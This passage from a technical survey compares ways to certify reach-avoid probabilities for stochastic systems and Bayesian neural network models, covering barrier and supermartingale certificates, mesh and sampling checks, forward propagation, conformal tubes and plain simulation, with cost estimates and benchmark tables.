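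$$R_i(x) \le \mathbb{E}\big[R_{i-1}(x') \mid x\big] - \alpha_{i-1} + \alpha_i + \beta_i,$$

with $R_0 \le \alpha_0$ there. If $R_H \ge \gamma$ at the starting states, the reach-avoid probability within $H$ steps is at least $\gamma - \alpha_H - \sum_i \beta_i$. Subtracting $\alpha_i$ from each $R_i$ recovers the Bellman inequality with slack $\beta_i$. The offset is there because a nonnegative polynomial cannot be exactly zero on a whole unsafe region without being zero everywhere.

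These conditions can be checked without a mesh. A polynomial that is a sum of squares cannot be negative, and searching for such a form is a convex optimisation problem. The table shows results for known polynomial dynamics on an eight-core machine.

| System | State variables | Steps | Degree | Certified bound | Simulated success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction map | 2 | 20 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 58 s |
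| Room temperature | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 453 s |
| Aircraft | 3 | 10 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 59 s |
| Aircraft | 3 | 20 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 263 s |
| Aircraft | 3 | 30 | 6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1,124 s |
| Room temperature | 3 | 10 | 6 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 5,989 s |

The aircraft's bound rises with the horizon, probably in part because the aircraft needs time to reach its target. The simulated figure has no stated horizon.

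The worst-case computation time grows as $(H+1)^3$ times the cube of the number of polynomial terms. For the aircraft, this formula predicts a 22-fold increase from 10 to 30 steps, and the measured increase was 19-fold. A polynomial of degree 6 has 84 terms in three variables, 924 in six and 18,564 in twelve. If the 59 seconds for ten steps in three variables scales the same way, ten steps would take about 22 hours in six variables and 20 years in twelve. At a fixed degree, the time grows polynomially with the number of variables, which is slower than for a grid, but complicated obstacles would probably need a higher degree.

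A single polynomial for all steps removes the factor $(H+1)^3$, but the finite-horizon bound that Mazouz and colleagues give for it, $\gamma - \alpha - H\beta$, does not hold as printed. Their proof assumes that the function is at most $\alpha$ on safe states outside the goal when no steps remain, which the listed conditions do not require. For example, if a system never moves, a function equal to 1 around the start and 0 on the unsafe set meets every condition with $\beta = 0$, and the formula gives a probability of 1 of reaching a goal that the system never reaches. The unlimited-horizon bound $\gamma - \alpha$ is sound if every run must end in the goal or the unsafe set, as it must under Gaussian noise in a bounded safe region. The proof for a separate polynomial at each step does not have this gap.

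Single functions also performed worse in practice. With an unlimited horizon, the aircraft's bound was 0 at polynomial degrees 10 and 20 and rose to 0.90 only at degree 24. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) similarly reports that, for safety alone, single functions generally had to be high-degree polynomials to give useful bounds.

### Where the dimension comes back

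Neural certificates avoid the polynomial template but need some other check. The verifier of Žikelić and colleagues places a mesh of points over the state space. At each point $\tilde x$ it tests a slightly stronger version of the decrease condition, which in the later form used by Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, is

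$$\mathbb{E}\big[M(x') \mid \tilde x\big] < M_{\min}(\tilde x) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_M L_f (L_\pi + 1).$$

Here $M_{\min}(\tilde x)$ is a lower bound on $M$ over the cell around $\tilde x$, computed by interval bound propagation, and $L_M$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. Moving the current state by $\tau$ changes the expected next value of $M$ by at most $\tau K$, so if the test passes at a mesh point, the condition holds throughout its cell.

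If $K = 20$ and the learned function satisfies the condition with a margin of 0.1, $\tau$ can be at most 0.005. Distance here is the sum of the absolute differences in the $n$ coordinates, so each cell has width $2\tau/n$, and covering a state space of side 1 takes $(100n)^n$ cells.

| State variables | Mesh cells | Time at 100 million cells per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | under a millisecond |
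| 3 | 27 million | 0.3 seconds |
| 4 | 25.6 billion | about 4 minutes |
| 6 | $4.7 \times 10^{16}$ | about 15 years |

This check still has two advantages over a cell table. It stores no values for the cells, and a certificate that does not depend on time needs only one check, whatever the horizon. Separate functions for each step lack the second advantage and, like the older methods with Lipschitz-based grid error, need a finer mesh for a longer horizon, because the same total loss leaves less slack per step.

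High target probabilities make the mesh finer still. $M$ must rise from at most 1 at the start to at least $1/(1-p)$ at the unsafe set, so

$$L_M \ge \frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{1}{1-p} - 1\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two sets. For $p = 0.999999$ and $d = 1$ this is about a million. Badings and colleagues train the logarithm of $M$ instead, which only has to rise by $\ln(1/(1-p))$, or 13.8. In the example with four positions, $M$ climbs from 1 to 64 in two steps, while its logarithm is a straight line with slope 2.08. Their decrease condition is $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{L(x')}] \le L(x) - \epsilon$, where $L$ is the learned logarithm. In a worked case with $p = 0.9999$, this allowed a mesh more than 60 times coarser along each axis. In four dimensions that would be about 13 million times fewer cells.

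They also tighten the Lipschitz constants. The standard method multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, which assumes that every layer stretches its input by the largest possible factor. Weighting the units by how much they affect the output and treating each ReLU as an average of the identity and another function lowered the constant of a small example network from 10 to 4. The computation takes about 0.2 seconds, while a competing solver usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a smaller constant.

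| Benchmark | State variables | Highest probability verified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 0.999999 | 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 0.999999 | 175 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.999999 | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 0.999999 | 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 0.999999 | 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | 0.9999 | 400 s |
| Four-variable benchmark | 4 | 0.9999 | within 90 minutes, in 5 of 10 runs |

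The times come from a workstation with one high-end graphics card. Without the two improvements, the same loop could not verify a probability above 0.8 for the pendulum within the half-hour limit. The verified probabilities are high, but no system tested has more state dimensions than the puck, and Badings and colleagues list the state dimension as a limitation.

### Solvers, splitting and samples

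Complete solvers, such as mixed-integer programs and satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) tools, treat the inequality as a logical formula and return either a proof or a counterexample. They do not need a mesh, so having many state variables is not in itself an obstacle, but large networks are. Verifying even simple properties of ordinary networks is NP-complete, and Badings and colleagues write that SMT does not scale to large ones. The expected value makes the problem harder because the formula needs a copy of the certificate network for each piece of the divided noise.

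Branch and bound starts with a few large boxes, computes bounds on both sides of the inequality over each box, and splits the boxes where the bounds don't settle whether it holds. The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with $n$. Badings and colleagues use a variant that shrinks each failing cell according to how badly it failed. It stops as soon as it finds a point where the condition is false, because a finer mesh would not make the condition true there. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) also uses interval bound propagation, for continuous-time systems, and demonstrates the method on a noisy pendulum with a neural controller.

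Only sampled checks take an amount of computation that does not depend on the dimension. If $s$ randomly drawn states show no violation, then with confidence $1-\alpha$ the violating states fill at most a fraction $\ln(1/\alpha)/s$ of the volume. With a million samples and $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, this bound is $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ in any dimension.

Violations that fill this small a share of the volume can still extend widely, since a twelve-dimensional cube with the same share spans 39% of the range of every variable. Runs also do not visit states uniformly, and a good policy may steer all of them through the same small region, which could be the one with the violations. The Bellman proof needs the inequality to hold wherever runs go, so a bound on the volume of violations alone gives no reach-avoid bound. Samari and colleagues put such statistical guarantees in a separate category from those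 that use Lipschitz constants. They also note that a failed search for a barrier certificate gives no information about whether the system is safe.

### What a Bayesian network adds

In principle, the framework of Žikelić and colleagues already covers a BNN that redraws its weights at every step, because their dynamics take a random disturbance at each step and the weights can be part of it. But their verifier bounds the expected value by dividing the range of the disturbance into pieces. With the puck's 554 weights and biases and four noise coordinates, even two pieces per coordinate would make $2^{558}$, or about $10^{168}$, pieces. Their method also needs a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics, and no finite constant holds for all networks if the weights are Gaussian.

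The second problem has a simple solution, although none of these papers states it for BNNs. The mesh argument only concerns the average over weights, so the average Lipschitz constant is enough:

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_w\big[M(f^w(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_w\big[M(f^w(x'))\big]\Big| \le L_M\, \mathbb{E}_w[L_{f^w}]\, \lVert x - x' \rVert,$$

where $f^w$ now includes the policy. If the posterior treats the layers as independent, the average of the product of layer norms is the product of their averages, which is finite. A few networks with steep outputs then do little harm.

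The average over weights is harder to bound. Weight boxes can bound it, but the posterior mass $u$ outside them must be given the worst-case value, which for a supermartingale is $1/(1-p)$. With $p = 0.99$ and $u = 0.001$, this adds 0.1 to the expected next value at every state, so the learned function has to fall by more than 0.1 to compensate. Without a time limit, even a small uncovered mass can make a certificate impossible.

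Randomly sampling the weights requires sample sizes like those found for cell tables. If the slack is 0.001 per step and the error bound must hold at 100 million mesh points over 50 steps with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 13 million independent posterior samples.

A posterior defined as a list of 500 networks is easier to handle because the expectation over the posterior is an exact average over the list, so only the four-dimensional noise has to be partitioned. A mesh check that takes a minute for one network would take about eight hours for 500, or somewhat less if many of the networks can share a bound.

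*BNN-DP* bounds averages over Gaussian weights without boxes. It may work better with learned functions than with cell tables, whose many jumps loosen its enclosures. One could train $W_{k+1}$ to be smooth and easy to enclose, though the bound would be somewhat looser near obstacles. Combining *BNN-DP* with learned functions appears to be untested.

### Bayesian controllers and Bayesian dynamics

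Some published guarantees for BNNs hold for all time, but they concern networks that control a system with known equations of motion. In 2021, Mathias Lechner and colleagues sought a safe weight set, a region of weight space such that the system stays safe forever if the controller only uses weights from it. They widen a box around the posterior in stages. At each stage, they train a network to mark out a set of states that the system cannot leave, and check the result by mixed-integer programming.

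Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers*, verify continuous-time systems in two stages. They first set the controller's weights to their means, approximate the resulting network by a polynomial, and compute how far the action may deviate from that polynomial while a barrier certificate still exists. They then draw weights from the posterior and keep the small neighbourhood around each draw if all its networks stay within the allowed deviation at every state. They report safe weight sets containing up to 95% of the posterior probability, including for a system with seven state variables.

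An engineer can enforce a safe weight set on a controller by discarding weight draws outside it, but doing the same to a dynamics model ignores some of its uncertainty. If the model redraws its weights at every step, a safe set containing 95% of the posterior probability guarantees safety for 50 steps with probability only $0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$. If the model keeps its first draw, the same set guarantees safety for all time with probability 0.95, and the controller methods might carry over with few changes, as long as the remaining noise is bounded.

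Two literature searches found no learned certificate for BNN dynamics, but two are too few to rule one out. The closest work is *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025), which learns a posterior over the coefficients of a polynomial model. It draws samples from the posterior, uses some of them to build a barrier function by sum-of-squares optimisation, and tests the barrier on the rest. If 500 independent test samples all pass, an exact binomial bound shows with 95% confidence that the barrier covers at least 99.4% of the posterior. The number of tests does not grow with the number of coefficients, which makes the idea attractive for networks, but each sampled network would still require a proof that the barrier conditions hold at every state.

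## Bounds from one starting state by forward propagation or simulation

Cell tables and learned functions bound the success probability from every state. Often only one starting state matters, such as the pad from which a drone takes off. One can then propagate the state distribution forward in time and skip the cells that the system almost never reaches. If the noise and the weights spread the puck's next state over about four cells along each axis, only 256 of the 30,625 cells matter at that step. The number still grows exponentially with dimension, but with a smaller base, and four cells along each of twelve axes make about 17 million.

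The result holds for only one starting state, so another start needs a new computation. There is also no table of the best actions from other states.

### One step forward

Even with Gaussian noise, the distribution of the state soon has no closed form, because nonlinear dynamics distort it. Figueiredo, Patane and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Propagation in Stochastic Systems via Mixture Models with Error Quantification*, replace it at each step with a simpler one. For $x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + v_t$ with Gaussian noise, this is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted average of Gaussian distributions. With a known $f$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, one step goes as follows:

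1. Find a box that holds nearly all the probability of the current mixture, and cut it into cells that each hold about 1%.
2. Compute the probability $\omega_i$ of each cell under the current mixture.
3. Treat every state in cell $i$ as if it were at the centre $c_i$. The next mixture is then $\sum_i \omega_i\, \mathcal{N}(f(c_i), \sigma^2 I)$.
4. Bound the error, split the cells that contribute most to it, and repeat until the error is small enough.

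They measure the error by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The bound $\mathrm{TV}_t$ at step $t$ leads to

$$\mathrm{TV}_{t+1} = \mathrm{TV}_t + \sum_i \omega_i \max_{x \in \text{cell } i} \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\lVert f(x) - f(c_i)\rVert}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

The old error carries over without growing, because applying the same random step to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart. The sum is the new error from moving each state to the centre of its cell.

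For small displacements, the erf term is about 0.4 times the displacement measured in noise standard deviations. If $f$ sends states in a typical cell up to $0.1\sigma$ away from $f(c_i)$, each step adds 0.04, and ten steps add 0.4. Keeping the total below 0.05 over 50 steps requires displacements of at most $0.0025\sigma$. If the state's distribution is $6\sigma$ wide and $f$ preserves distances, a uniform grid needs 1,200 cells per axis, or more than two trillion cells in total for four variables.

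The published tests are much smaller. The table compares the error bounds after five rounds of splitting cells with those of an evenly spaced grid with the same number of cells.

| System | State variables | Steps | Bound, first step | Bound, last step | Even grid, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two starting clusters | 2 | 10 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.092 |
| Linear, uniform noise | 2 | 5 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.048 |
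| Unstable polynomial | 2 | 7 | 0.004 | 0.099 | 0.179 |
| Car with constant speed | 3 | 5 | 0.028 | 0.198 | 1.00 |

The car's bound rises by about 0.04 per step. At that rate it would reach 1 after about 24 steps and become useless. Finer cells reduce the error but require more computation, because the work in step 2 grows with the square of the number of cells. In a one-step test of the polynomial system with noise variance 0.001, each round of splitting roughly quadrupled the number of cells, and the later rounds each halved the error. Overall, the error fell from 0.471 with 127 cells to 0.020 with 127,220.

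These bounds apply to each time step separately, which is not enough for reach-avoid. For the system with two starting clusters, Figueiredo and colleagues bound the probability of being inside an obstacle at each of ten steps, and every bound is within about six percentage points of the simulated value. But the ten bounds add up to 115%, so their sum does not limit the chance of being inside the obstacle at any of the ten steps. Based on the simulated values, that chance is between 38% and 81%.

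To fix this, one can merge all goal states into one state, "succeeded", and all unsafe states into another, "failed", and have a run stay in either state once it enters. Merging states cannot increase the total variation distance, so the error formula still holds if no cell crosses the edge of the goal or the safe set. The reach-avoid probability is then at least $p - \mathrm{TV}_N$, where $p$ is the mixture's probability of "succeeded" at step $N$.

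### Errors that shrink over time

*Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) points out that the total variation bound grows linearly with time whatever the dynamics. It instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the dynamics pull nearby states together, they also pull the two distributions together, so old errors shrink over time.

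Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti (2025), in *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise*, keep the noise Gaussian and replace only the state distribution with points. In its simplest form, their error radius satisfies

$$\theta_{k+1} \le \theta_\omega + L\,(\theta_k + \varepsilon),$$

where $L$ is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states, $\varepsilon$ is the error from replacing the distribution with points, and $\theta_\omega$ allows for uncertainty about the noise distribution. If $L < 1$, the radius never rises above the larger of its starting value and $(\theta_\omega + L\varepsilon)/(1-L)$, however long the horizon. The table takes a known start, known noise and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

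| $L$ | Radius after 10 steps | After 50 steps | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | unbounded |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 12.8 | unbounded |

The recursion can be far too pessimistic because it applies the worst-case stretch at every step. With the force held fixed, one step of the puck's motion stretches distances by a factor of up to 1.16, which compounds to about 1,600 over 50 steps, whereas the true stretch never exceeds about 5. Counting velocity errors ten times as heavily as position errors lowers the factor to 1.004 per step, or 1.24 over 50 steps, so the bound depends strongly on the units used for position and velocity.

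The 2025 papers also tighten the bound by using a local stretch factor around each point. In regions where the function is steep but the system rarely goes, they replace the factor with a constant and weight it by the small probability of the system being there.

Adams and colleagues tested 20 steps on three systems with two variables and a model of water tanks with four. One of the two-variable systems is a pendulum modelled by an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 64 units. With ten mixture components, increasing the number of points from 10 to 1,000 reduced the pendulum's radius only from 0.447 to 0.355, so most of the error had another source. Adams and colleagues attribute the pendulum's growing radius to loose bounds on the network's slope.

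Another system multiplies the state by 0.8 at each step and rotates it in opposite directions on either side of a line. The published radii rise with the noise uncertainty exactly as the recursion predicts for $L = 0.8$. But two nearby states on opposite sides of the line land far apart, so $L = 0.8$ does not hold across the line. Unless the code treats the jump separately, the radii for this system are not guaranteed.

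A Wasserstein radius does not directly bound the probability of an event, since a tiny shift can carry a distribution across the edge of an obstacle. One has to allow a margin $r$. For the version of the distance that averages squared distances,

$$P(x \in G) \ge \hat P(x \in G \text{ and at least } r \text{ from its edge}) - (\theta/r)^2.$$

At the pendulum's radius of 0.355, limiting the loss to 0.05 requires a margin of 1.6. The pendulum starts near $(-2, 0.8)$, so a margin that large would rule out almost any obstacle course on that scale.

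### Adding random weights

In a BNN, $f(c_i)$ is itself a random vector with no closed-form distribution. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) approximates such outputs with a Gaussian mixture and proves a bound on the Wasserstein distance between the mixture and the true distribution. At each layer, the method replaces the distribution of the units' values with a finite list of weighted points. The next layer's Gaussian weights map each point to an exactly Gaussian output, so the whole list gives a Gaussian mixture. The method adds up the errors from all layers to get the bound.

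The method works for both untrained networks and posteriors trained by variational inference. Small mixtures were usually accurate in the paper's tests, but the computation required grew with depth. The guarantee holds at a finite set of inputs, which is enough for forward propagation because it evaluates the network only at the points $c_i$. The paper applies the method to image classification and the choice of priors, not to dynamics.

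The two methods could fit together as follows, although the papers here do not report trying it. If the model redraws its weights at every step, one can compare two states under the same weights and noise. This gives

$$\theta_{k+1} \le \theta_{\text{net}} + \bar L\,(\theta_k + \varepsilon), \qquad \bar L = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_w\big[L_w^2\big]},$$

where $\theta_{\text{net}}$ is the error of the mixture approximation and $L_w$ is the stretch factor of the network with weights $w$, including the policy. The number of weights enters only through $\theta_{\text{net}}$ and $\bar L$. If $\bar L$ is above 1, which is likely given the loose slope bounds for the pendulum, the bound will be useful only over short horizons.

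The number of points is also a problem in high dimensions, because the convergence theorem of Figueiredo and colleagues requires a number exponential in $n$ for a uniform grid. With a stretch factor of 1, a region of size 1 and an error of 0.1, the grid needs 400 points for two variables, 640,000 for four and about $3 \times 10^{16}$ for ten. In practice, they place points only where the probability is high, and their benchmarks include a ten-dimensional model of a neural network.

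### Tubes around a prediction

Another approach encloses whole runs in a tube instead of following distributions. The tube consists of boxes around a predicted trajectory, one per time step. If a run stays in the tube with probability at least $1-\delta$, the tube avoids all unsafe states, and its box at some step lies inside the goal, then the reach-avoid probability is at least $1-\delta$. Tubes work poorly when runs split around an obstacle, because a box wide enough to cover the paths on both sides also contains the obstacle.

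The simplest construction limits the prediction error of each coordinate at each step and applies a union bound. Twelve coordinates and 50 steps give 600 errors, so a total failure probability of 0.05 leaves about $8 \times 10^{-5}$ for each. If the errors are Gaussian with known spread, this only widens each interval from ±1.96 to ±3.93 standard deviations. If the limits are learned from samples, the smaller failure probability requires far more samples.

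Conformal inference learns such limits without assuming a distribution. It computes an error score for each of $m$ independent calibration runs and takes the $\lceil (m+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$-th smallest as the limit. A new run is equally likely to have any rank among the $m+1$ scores, so its score stays within the limit with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The rank used for the limit cannot exceed $m$, so the method needs at least 19 runs for $\epsilon = 0.05$ and about 12,000 for $\epsilon = 8 \times 10^{-5}$.

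Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, avoid the union bound by giving each run a single score,

$$R = \max_j \alpha_j R^j,$$

where $R^j$ is the error of one coordinate at one step and the weights $\alpha_j$ put all the errors on a common scale. If $R$ is below its limit $R^*$, every error $R^j$ is below $R^*/\alpha_j$ at the same time. They train a network to predict a whole trajectory from its starting state, together with the weights. They then compute a region that encloses the network's predictions for all starts in a set, and widen it by $R^*/\alpha_j$ in each component.

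Their largest system is a quadcopter with 12 state variables, simulated for 100 steps. For a 99.99% guarantee they used 20,000 calibration runs, whereas their earlier method, which took a union over 1,200 components, needed at least 24 million. Training took about two hours, and computing the region took under three minutes. Of 300,000 new test runs, 99.99% had scores within the limit. The other two systems each have two state variables and run for 50 steps. None of the three is a BNN, but the method needs only simulated runs, so it would apply unchanged to a BNN, whether the model redraws its weights at every step or keeps them for the whole run.

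The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets. With 20,000 runs and a target of 99.99%, the limit is the second-largest score. A standard result on ranks then gives 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 0.024%, more than twice the nominal 0.01%. The guarantee also averages over random starts drawn from the set of starting states, so the failure probability could be higher for a particular start.

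Hashemi and colleagues also allow for a real system that differs from the simulator. If the two trajectory distributions are within total variation distance $\tau$, the guaranteed probability falls by about $\tau$. In one two-variable test with a shift of about 0.21, a tube built for a 77% guarantee without this allowance contained only 56.5% of runs, while the tube with the allowance contained 95.9%. The same allowance could extend a guarantee for a BNN model to the real system, but this requires a credible value for $\tau$.

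### Counting successful runs

Estimating the reach-avoid probability from one start does not require a tube. One can simulate the model and count how often it succeeds. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of successes among $s$ independent runs is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability, with confidence at least $1-\alpha$, if

$$s \ge \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 95% confidence, the formula gives 18,445 runs. This number doesn't depend on the state dimension or the horizon, because each run contributes a single yes or no. Higher dimensions and longer horizons only make each run take longer.

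| Error | 95% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18,445 runs | 72,544 runs |
| 0.001 | about 1.8 million | about 7.3 million |

For the puck over 50 steps, 18,445 runs take about 920,000 network evaluations, which one core should finish in seconds, while the published certificate took 540 core-hours. When success is nearly certain, an exact binomial bound needs fewer runs than Hoeffding's inequality. If all 18,445 runs succeed, the exact bound puts the probability of success above 0.9998 with 95% confidence.

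### Why compute certified bounds at all

For a fixed policy and a known start, simulating the model takes less computation and is more accurate than any certified method described so far, so certificates must be justified on other grounds.

The strongest argument for the cell table is that it covers all starting states. Simulating from the centre of each of the puck's 30,625 cells, with an error of 0.01 at all of them at once, would take about 70,000 runs per cell and under a day on one core, but it would give no guarantee between the centres. If the policy takes the same action throughout a cell, the erf formula above also limits how much the success probability can vary within the cell, and this error arises only once, at the first step. With $\sigma = 0.02$, limiting this error to 0.02 would still require cells about 60 times narrower along each axis, or more than ten million times as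 many cells. The cell table gives a valid but loose bound on the coarse grid.

The same 18,445 runs, each from a random starting state, estimate the average success probability over the whole state space in any dimension. Wicker and colleagues also mostly report averages for their certificates. But a high average does not rule out a small region from which every run fails. If that region fills 1% of the state space, it lowers the average by at most 0.01.

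Policy optimisation is a weaker argument for the backward recursion. The recursion returns a complete policy, whereas simulation only evaluates the policy it is given. But one can find a policy by any method, including the recursion, and then test it on fresh simulated runs. The runs must be fresh because the policy that scores best among many on one set of runs usually looks better than it is. The recursion is useful here for finding policies, and the higher simulated success it brought on the puck's courses does not depend on the certificate.

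Simulation cannot give complete certainty, but this matters little. Going from 95% to 99.9999% confidence takes only four times as many runs, and a 5% chance that the estimate is off by more than 0.01 is a minor worry when the choice of posterior alone nearly doubled the puck's average bound. The real system also still needs testing after a BNN is certified. Samari and colleagues write that formal methods remove the need for costly testing after the design, which may be true when the equations are exact. Very small failure probabilities take more runs to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure is rarer than one in a billion takes about three billion successful runs.

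Simulation also needs a single distribution to draw from. If the noise is known only to lie in some set of distributions, or if an opponent chooses the disturbance, one would have to simulate the worst case, and finding it is a separate search problem. Interval models and Wasserstein balls cover the whole set at once, but their bounds loosen as the allowed uncertainty grows. When Adams and colleagues raised the allowed uncertainty in the pendulum's noise from 0.001 to 0.1, the radius after 20 steps grew from 0.42 to 2.49.
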